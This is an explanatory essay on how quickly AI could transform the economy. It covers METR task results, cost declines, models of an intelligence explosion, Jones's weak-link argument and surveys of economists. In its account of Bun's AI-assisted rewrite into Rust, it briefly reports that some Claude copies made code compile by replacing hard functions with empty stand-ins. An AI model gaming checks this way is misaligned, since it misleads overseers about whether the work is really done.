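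A larger problem is that most jobs are not like these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, included new results on much longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

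Reinforcement learning probably explains both the fast progress and this weakness. It works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much less well when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. The time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI is rapidly getting better at software work, but much weaker evidence of how soon it could run a sales team or settle a disputed insurance claim.

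### Lower costs

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

How fast the cost of AI falls varies a great deal with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold on a harder set, AIME 2024. The cost of a steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell far more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 over the forty years from 1830 to 1870. The cost of AI would fall by as much in just over four months at Epoch's rate and in under ten months at the AIME 2024 rate.

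Lower costs mainly speed up adoption, because a use that isn't worth paying for this year may be worth it next year. They also remove some obstacles other than price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A clinic that can't send patients' records to an AI company could therefore run a fairly recent model on its own computer.

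But computing is often a small part of the cost of using AI. Suppose an insurer spends $2 on computing for each claim and $8 on an employee who checks the result. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would reduce the total only from $10 to $8.15. To save much more, the insurer would have to trust the system enough to check fewer claims.

Falling prices could also help explain Korinek's remark to Cole that "by some measures" AI production has been growing by more than 2,000 percent a year, or more than 21-fold. He didn't say which measures, but if spending on AI rises 2.5-fold in a year, the rate he gives for investment, and each dollar buys 13 times as much, the quantity of AI supplied rises more than 30-fold. Its value to the economy grows far more slowly, because demand doesn't keep up with capacity. For example, a law firm that can draft 20 times as many contracts doesn't gain 20 times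 as many clients.

### Can AI do the reorganising?

Electricity and computers were slow to affect the economy largely because people had to rebuild factories and offices around them. Unlike an electric motor, AI can do some of the redesign needed for its own adoption, especially when that means rewriting software.

In one well-documented case from May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to convert Bun, his toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner chose Rust because it automatically catches many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to convert its 535,496 lines, with no time for other improvements. At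 list prices, the AI use would have cost about $165,000.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before extending it to all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another made the corrections.

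The first full draft did not run. The copies of Claude fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through Bun's existing tests, cutting failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Some copies interfered with each other's files, and others got code to compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner dealt with these problems by changing the copies' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. After 11 days, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

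Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and the estimate of a year's work is his own. But other people can check that the new version exists and works. Willison (2026) inspected his installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet generally available, which fits Sumner's account that the tool already used the Rust code. Sumner reports that the conversion introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 older ones.

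The speed matters because, according to Sumner, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language until very recently. American manufacturers around 1900 were similarly stuck with their steam-powered plants. If AI makes it cheap to replace old software, a bank or hospital could within months get past one of the main obstacles to reorganising.

Governments could also use AI to rewrite old computer systems, which were one reason many American states struggled to pay the expanded unemployment benefits on time in 2020. AI that can do this would speed up adjustment as well as disruption, which makes Korinek's "only a few years" somewhat less alarming.

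Code is unusually easy to convert this way, however. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, so Claude could check automatically whether the new version behaved like the old one. A hospital that reorganises its admissions has no comparable tests and may discover a mistake only when it harms a patient. Sumner could also approve the change himself, whereas the hospital would have to persuade its doctors, insurers and regulators.

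In the conversion, Sumner also deliberately kept Bun's structure and behaviour the same, much as the owners of the Taftville mill kept their old shafts. To get the larger gains from electricity, someone had to work out a new factory layout. The conversion shows that AI can carry out a precise plan for rebuilding very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can come up with the plan.

Even for Bun, putting the new code into use took longer than writing it. The conversion took 11 days, and Sumner accepted the new version on 14 May. Anthropic's coding tool did not start using it until 17 June. On 8 July, almost two months after the conversion, Bun's other users could still get it only as a test release.

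Firms would have much less to reorganise if AI could do a whole job. A publisher that switches from a freelance illustrator to an image generator still sends out a description and gets back a picture, so it doesn't have to redesign its process. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into most offices just as easily. Current models fall short of that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

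### When AI improves AI

The most dramatic forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The mathematician Irving John Good described it in the 1960s, when he predicted that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Economists have since turned the idea into equations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a simple one:

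$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

- $A$ is the quality of AI software, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it improves.
- $E$ is the amount of research effort.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

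While people do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Full automation changes this. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, doubling $A$ also doubles $E$. Replacing $E$ with a multiple of $A$ and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The constant $c$ reflects, among other things, how many chips are available. Growth accelerates without limit if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, stays at a constant rate if they are equal, and slows down if $\beta$ is greater.

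If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.6, then when software quality doubles, the extra AI researchers raise its growth rate by 74 percent, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by 34 percent. Multiplied together, the two effects make growth about 15 percent faster, so the next doubling takes less time than the last.

The table shows this case and two others. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a figure from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that is based on estimates of how fast better software is reducing the computing needed to train a model. The values of $\lambda-\beta$ are illustrative. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

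| $\lambda-\beta$ | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5, 3.9, 3.4 | 26 months | Reaches infinity after about 35 months |
| 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 45 months | Continues at the same rate |
| −0.2 | 4.5, 5.2, 5.9 | 91 months | Keeps slowing |

Software quality can't really become infinite, so the equation breaks down at 35 months, a point economists call a *singularity*. Something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would slow progress before then.

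The result also depends heavily on the starting speed. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an older estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, efficiency would double about every seven and a half months, and the 35 months would stretch to almost five years.

Even in the slowing case, the computing needed to do the same work falls a thousandfold in under eight years, which is fast by historical standards. Whether growth is "explosive" in the mathematical sense therefore matters less for the next few years than whether full automation happens and how fast progress is when it does. But this gain in efficiency doesn't make AI a thousand times more useful to a dentist, for example.

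### Korinek's model of the whole economy

The equation above covers only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, extends the idea to the whole economy with a model of two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research speeds up research in others, as when better AI helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computing and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find.

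"Explosive" growth technically means here that the growth rate itself keeps rising. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the word for growth about ten times faster than today's. An economy now growing at 2.5 percent a year would instead grow at 25 percent, doubling its output in about three years.

In their column, Davidson and colleagues put the condition in terms of money, saying that growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output. As with compound interest, the returns are reinvested and produce further returns. If each dollar produced 50 cents to reinvest, those 50 cents produced 25, and so on, the total would never exceed $2. If each dollar produced 90 cents, the total would approach $10. At a dollar or more, it would grow without limit.

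In the model, whether an economy meets the condition depends on labour's current share of income, how strongly returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Using estimates from earlier research, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and that automating 13 percent would make growth explosive. Automating a task in computer hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in producing ordinary goods and services, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly than returns elsewhere.

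American workers already use generative AI in about 6 percent of their hours, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 13 percent threshold. It covers hours in which a person works with AI, while the model counts only tasks that AI does instead of a person. The threshold also leaves out weak links, the unautomated tasks that could hold back total output. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only just above the threshold could still take many decades to reach the explosion.

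A fast growth explosion needs much more automation. In the paper's simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, and the singularity arrives within six years. The column calls this simulation a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation that ignores weak links. However, the paper finds that weak links would not prevent explosive growth if AI kept automating new tasks fast enough.

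Korinek's "as little as three years" is half the paper's figure of six. He may have had more favourable assumptions in mind, but he gives none in the interview beyond full automation of AI research. Six years is the better figure to quote because the paper states the assumptions behind it, though that period also starts only once AI has taken over software research.

### How close is automated research?

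AI already speeds up AI research considerably. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people had eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a model only months newer. Those with Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the experiment was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure.

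AI probably still can't do the research alone. In June, METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On one open-ended task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By the autumn, Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 at work that a computer can check, but METR (2026) still thought, with some uncertainty, that the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

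The remaining gap is in judgement, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing, where progress is hardest to measure. Nobody can reliably say whether AI will close it in one year or ten. Until then, the existing speed-up is no reason to expect faster progress than the trend in time horizons suggests, because the trend's recent part already includes AI's help.

### Would it spread beyond software?

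Automating AI research would directly improve only AI's capabilities. Firms would still have to use the better models to change what they produce and how they produce it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. Automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. But it would require factories, robots and mines, which take much longer to build than software takes to update.

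Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance less by 2030 than the digital parts. A model might suggest a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors still have to test it on patients. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the feedback loops outside AI's own algorithms could take five to 20 years instead of a few months. Korinek's "only a few years" would fit only the low end of that range.

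Office work needs few new machines, so AI could change it much sooner. In his interview with the Complexity Science Hub, Korinek predicted that AI would probably be able to do any remote worker's job "within just a few years". He expected technology, finance and consulting firms to adopt it first, and health care and education to move more slowly because of regulation. If he is right, many office workers could lose their jobs long before national growth becomes explosive, while farms, building sites and hospitals change little.

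## What could still make the transformation take decades?

AI could keep improving quickly and still take decades to transform the economy. The economist Charles Jones argues that the tasks AI can't do may hold back total output, however well it does the rest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations may be slow to hand over even the tasks it can do. Neither argument depends on AI progress stalling, so an impressive new model doesn't refute them. But both concern the economy as a whole, and some occupations could lose work much sooner.

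### Output with a weak link

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but an economist who uses one is not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but the economist still has to decide which matrix to invert. That decision is a weak link that limits how much the faster tasks can raise productivity.

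Suppose a law firm's output depends equally on drafting contracts and negotiating them. Let $A$ be the amount of drafting the firm gets done and $B$ the amount of negotiating. If the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other, is 1/2, output is:

$$Y=\frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{A}+\frac{0.5}{B}}$$

When $A$ and $B$ are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises $A$ to 10 while $B$ stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. Raising $A$ to 100 increases output only to 1.98. Output never exceeds 2, however large $A$ becomes, because somebody still has to negotiate every contract.

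Drafting's share of the firm's income also falls as drafting becomes abundant, from half at the start to about 9 percent once $A$ reaches 10. Jones (2026), in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, shows a similar pattern for the United States, where information technology's share of national output has been only about 3 to 4.5 percent since 1985 because prices fell as fast as use grew.

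Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their model of the whole economy on the general form of this equation. They use a continuous range of tasks, but a sum is easier to read:

$$Y = Z\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = k_iK_i + l_iL_i$$

- $Y$ is total output, and $Y_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done.
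- $\alpha_i$ (alpha) is the importance of task $i$.
- $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the machines and the workers assigned to the task, and $k_i$ and $l_i$ are how much each machine or worker can do. Because the two terms are simply added, a firm can replace all the workers on a task once machines do it more cheaply.
- $Z$ covers other sources of productivity, such as better products.
- $\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit the total.

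The law firm is the case with two tasks, weights of 0.5, $Z$ equal to 1 and $\sigma$ equal to 1/2.

Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that currently account for a share $s$ of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table applies this formula to several shares of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of $\sigma$ is 0.3.

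| Share of GDP that AI does infinitely well | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33 percent (cognitive labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 1 or 2 percent richer. The one-third share for cognitive labour assumes that labour earns two-thirds of GDP and that half of those earnings pay for work that people could do remotely on a computer. Even infinite productivity in all such work would add only 19 percent to output (18 in Jones and Tonetti's draft). Taylor (2026), in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, also reports 19 percent but describes it as the gain from automating half of all economic inputs, for which the formula gives 35 percent.

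The effect on output depends heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.75, automating cognitive labour would more than triple output, and at 1, unlimited software would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour. That supports a value of $\sigma$ below 1 but doesn't establish the exact figure. The elasticity is also likely to be higher over ten years than over one, since firms can redesign products to need less of whatever is scarce.

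The table also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If the law firm's drafters all became negotiators, $B$ would double to 2 and output could reach 4 instead of 2. But retraining them takes time, so slow adjustment would help keep the gains small.

### An explosion that takes forty years

Machines take over more tasks every year. To estimate how fast, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the country would have missed at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

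So AI's growing skill at programming matters less for national growth than how many other kinds of work it can take over.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth with a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas allow more automation. In the first simulation, automation continues at its historical pace. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

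A simplified version of the second simulation has the same form as the equation for self-improving software:

$$\frac{1}{X}\frac{dX}{dt}=gX^{\Phi-1}$$

Here $X$ is income, $g$ is its initial growth rate and $\Phi$ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. When $\Phi$ is greater than 1, income reaches infinity after $1/((\Phi-1)g)$ years. With a $\Phi$ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, that takes about 23 years. In the full simulation, it takes about 40 years because the weak links slow growth.

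The most explosive software example, with a $\lambda-\beta$ of 0.2, reached infinity in under three years, even though its feedback was only about a fifth as strong, because it started out growing much faster. The quality of AI software might double in months, while an economy growing at 4.2 percent a year needs about 17 years to double. Someone can therefore accept that AI may soon improve explosively and still expect the economy to take decades to transform.

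However, these dates are not forecasts. The second simulation already differs from reality, because it starts in 2020 with growth at twice the actual American rate. In Jones's May slides, growth in 2040 is 13 percent, up from just under 10 percent in the draft five weeks earlier. Jones and Tonetti also call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people do, within private business, would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

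Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* describes two scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years (Jones, 2026). In the first, AI speeds up research and then helps design robots that do physical work, and growth might exceed 10 percent a year. In the second, "business as usual", AI might only sustain the growth in American income per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. Jones adds that AI could still matter a great deal in this case, because growth might have slowed without it.

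Jones thinks the future probably lies between the two. He says growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly every weak link. He also says that nobody knows what automating intelligence will do and that his view may well be wrong in many respects.

The essay discloses that Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the paper had reached the proof stage. Since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford University and employed by Anthropic, where Korinek also works. The timing makes it unlikely that the job influenced his argument, and an AI company has little to gain from the view that its product will change the economy slowly.

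### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how long people will take to let AI do more tasks, rather than how much output would rise if it did, which is Jones's question. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI's effects to be profound but slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

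Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, application and adoption. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is application, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is adoption. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* divides adoption into two steps. Individual lawyers first have to learn what the tool is good for. Firms, courts and legislatures then have to change their structures and rules, which often requires many people to act together. Faster invention doesn't by itself speed up any of the later stages.

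Safety is one reason adoption is slow. Epic, a maker of hospital records software, sold a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its warnings could come after treatment had begun. A hospital that has had this experience will reasonably test the next system for longer, however capable it is. Jones gives another example, self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since the US defence research agency DARPA held its race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

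AI developers also can't download everything they need to know, because much of what experienced staff know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A hospital ward clerk may know which consultant answers messages and which form the laboratory really needs. An AI system would have to learn such things on the job, perhaps separately in every organisation, and privacy rules may stop one hospital from sharing its lessons with another.

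Regulation and politics can delay adoption even when the benefits are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. They add that earlier software has often already sped up the parts of a job that AI does well, leaving the parts that depend on regulation or other people. The weak-link argument therefore also applies within a single office. In law, they expect some of the gains to cancel out, as when AI helps both sides of a lawsuit produce more documents.

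The guide's evidence on adoption is less convincing. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a sign of slow adoption, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. OpenAI removed this obstacle by changing its own product, and users had to learn almost nothing, but obstacles inside a hospital or a court are much harder for an AI company to remove.

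Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would change their conclusion, because a better model design doesn't remove a licensing rule. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, but when they wrote the guide in September 2025, they thought the field was nowhere close to that. That assessment looks less secure now that AI is speeding up AI research, although people still direct the work.

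Although they expect slow change, they argue that AI's social effects are so hard to predict that institutions need to be able to respond quickly to surprises. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil places them among "the patient" and Korinek among "the alarmed", but concludes that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing which side is right.

### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Acemoglu argues that very large productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do. He reasons that the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on, multiplied by the proportion of their cost that it saves.

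In his 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks and save about 14 percent on their cost. Multiplying the two figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. He lowered this estimate to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, which brought it close to the 0.55 percent he still cited in June 2026.

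With the same savings on each task, AI would have to do about 70 percent of tasks to produce a gain of 10 percent. If it halved the cost of each task, it would still have to do 20 percent of them, more than four times Acemoglu's estimate. A system that could do that much varied work would be a long way towards general intelligence.

The multiplication is sound for modest changes, but the result depends on the accuracy of the two numbers multiplied. Jones and Tonetti note that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his estimate. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent also combines a judgement of what language models could do in 2023 with a study of when computer vision was worth its cost, and both have changed a great deal since then. His estimate shows how little AI would add if firms used it only for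 a narrow range of tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the range will stay narrow until 2034.

### How long would the weak links last?

Jones and Korinek agree that growth could explode once AI has automated nearly everything, and disagree mainly about how soon that could happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

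In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows. Past machines each did a narrow set of tasks, so engineers had to invent a new one for each weak link. A sufficiently general AI agent could move on to the next link without a new machine being designed. Jones and Tonetti base their fastest case on the computer industry's past, and no past machine was that general.

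Much office work includes steps that AI agents might remove, such as copying figures between two programs, chasing a late approval or checking a colleague's spreadsheet. *Writing vs shipping code* describes such a step in programming. An AI agent can write a complete change to a program, but a person still has to review it before the project accepts it, so even unlimited AI-written code brings only a limited gain. However, the conversion of Bun suggests that AI can also do much of the reviewing where computers can test the result.

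Some work will stay human because people want it to. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep running kindergarten classrooms, helping patients with dementia through confused nights and negotiating delicate deals for several decades. If such tasks made up 5 percent of the economy and AI did everything else infinitely well, output would rise only 3.6-fold at their preferred elasticity, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people themselves improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to them. That would also keep people involved by choice, but a firm that checked its AI's work less often than its rivals could charge less.

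Growth may also stay slow for a long time and then speed up. In the law firm example, doubling the drafting at the start raises output by a third. Once drafting is unlimited, doubling the negotiating doubles output. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, moving from 95 to 99 percent automation would double output, from 3.6 to 7.2 times its original level. In their slower simulation, an economy whose growth eventually explodes is indistinguishable for 75 years from one whose growth never does. Weak links therefore give societies more time to adapt, but national growth figures would show little sign that growth was about to speed up.

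Growth could speed up before every task is automated, though. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation that includes several factors that slow growth. The simulated world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, which is about the peak rate of East Asia's fastest-growing economies in the twentieth century. The 40 percent can't be compared directly with Jones and Tonetti's 81 percent, because machines took over most of those tasks long before modern AI.

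### New firms

Slow reorganisation matters less if new firms can replace the old ones. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that institutions will absorb AI slowly even if the technology improves itself. Its title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new businesses drive out established ones. An accounting firm that starts in 2027 with five people and many AI agents has no old procedures to dismantle or existing staff to retrain. Similarly, American factories got the most out of electric motors in new buildings rather than converted ones.

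New firms still need customers, money and often a licence. A new hospital has to satisfy the same regulator as an old one, and a new bank has to persuade people to trust it with their savings. Online shopping shows how long it can take to win customers. Amazon began selling books in 1995 and had no shops to reorganise, but thirty years later online sales made up only about a sixth of American retail sales.

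Some older businesses had much less time than that average suggests. Borders, once the second-largest bookshop chain in the United States, closed in 2011, when online sales were only about 5% of retail sales. AI start-ups could likewise ruin an established trade long before they change the national figures. In trades such as translation or bookkeeping, they could also grow faster than Amazon did, because they need no warehouses and can deliver the work over the internet.

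### Slow growth with fast losses

Jones's model implies that AI could eliminate an occupation without much effect on GDP. If AI did all the work that now earns 2 percent of national income, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by 1 or 2 percent, but everybody who used to do that work would need another job.

Whether workers gain or lose depends on how much of their job AI can do. Jones compares radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. When AI does 75 percent of a job, the remaining quarter can become more valuable. A driverless car does the driver's whole job, so Jones expects drivers' pay to fall. The same technology could therefore raise wages in one occupation while it ruins another, and the average wage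 might hardly change.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes a shift of this kind. In every scenario, employment moves out of cognitive occupations, where wages grow more slowly than they would have without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster. An office worker would then have to move into a different kind of work, such as care or construction, which takes longer than finding another office job. The employment gap that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports among young workers might be an early example, to the extent that AI caused it.

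Even economists who see little national effect so far worry about particular groups. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory disagrees with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how near and how large the disruption is, but that both consider early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI the most vulnerable.

Weak links could also make some harms happen sooner. The model of the economy as a chain draws heavily on the work of the economist Michael Kremer, who named his version after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. AI has to strengthen almost every link before the economy benefits fully, but an attacker needs to break only one to do damage. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Banks and laboratories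 would need to prepare for such attacks well before economic growth accelerated.

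## How did economists who signed and who refused judge the argument?

The economists who publicly criticised the statement objected mainly to its closing call to steer AI, and much less to its forecast. Andrew McAfee and Noah Smith turned down invitations to sign, and John Cochrane and David Henderson attacked the text after its release. All four think AI could greatly affect the economy, and Henderson accepts the whole forecast. Surveys suggest that the typical economist expects slower change than Korinek warned of, but none of the surveys covered his exact claim.

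### Years or decades

McAfee and Brynjolfsson have written together about technology and work for 15 years. They co-founded Workhelix, which helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. McAfee refused when Brynjolfsson asked him to sign, and gave his reasons in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

McAfee thought the forecast about AI's power was too weak and would have used a stronger verb than "may". He accepted that AI, as a general-purpose technology, will transform the economy, but he doubted the "vastly shorter time frame". He asked whether that meant years instead of decades, and whether AI would transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030, and answered, "I truly don't think so."

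McAfee's doubt about 2030 is a good objection to Korinek's "only a few years". It is a weaker objection to the statement itself, because someone who shared that doubt but expected the transformation to run until 2045 could still sign.

McAfee then rewrote the statement, keeping its three points. In his version, AI "is likely to become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". He promises major gains in living standards before he mentions harms, and he leaves out both job displacement and the Industrial Revolution. He writes that AI's "benefits and shocks might come quickly" because it is improving so fast. He keeps the words "must act now" in his last point, but he wants people to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" instead of institutions to steer AI.

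The two collaborators disagree less about how fast change could come than McAfee's refusal to sign suggests. He won't predict an unprecedented transformation within a few years, but he thinks fast shocks are plausible enough to prepare for.

### What economists forecast

In the Wall Street Journal's June survey of 16 economists, *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026), eight expected no net change in the number of jobs and five expected a net loss. Platformer counted three who expected a gain, but Chandar, a member of the panel, counts two out of 15 respondents in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, so one economist may not have answered. Everyone who answered expected AI to raise productivity.

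The question about jobs had no time horizon, so two economists could give opposite answers and hold nearly the same view of the next five years. That makes the answers almost useless for judging Korinek's claim. Acemoglu and Chandar, who worked on the payroll study with Brynjolfsson, were among the five who predicted a loss. But Chandar was thinking of roughly the next 50 years, and he expected fewer people to work mainly because AI would make them rich enough not to need a job. He suspects that those who answered "no change" meant a very small change or a very uncertain one.

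In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, asked a panel of economists how AI would affect American employment over the next year. Fifty-two percent expected at least a mild drag, 35 percent expected a gain and 13 percent expected no effect. Yet on average the panel forecast that unemployment would rise only from 4.29 percent to 4.38 percent by June 2027. Even the pessimists seem mostly to have expected an effect too small to notice in the national rate.

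The most informative survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the source of the median growth forecast of 2.5 percent a year through 2030. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

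Its great advantage is that it separated what AI will be able to do from what that would do to the economy. Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
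- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

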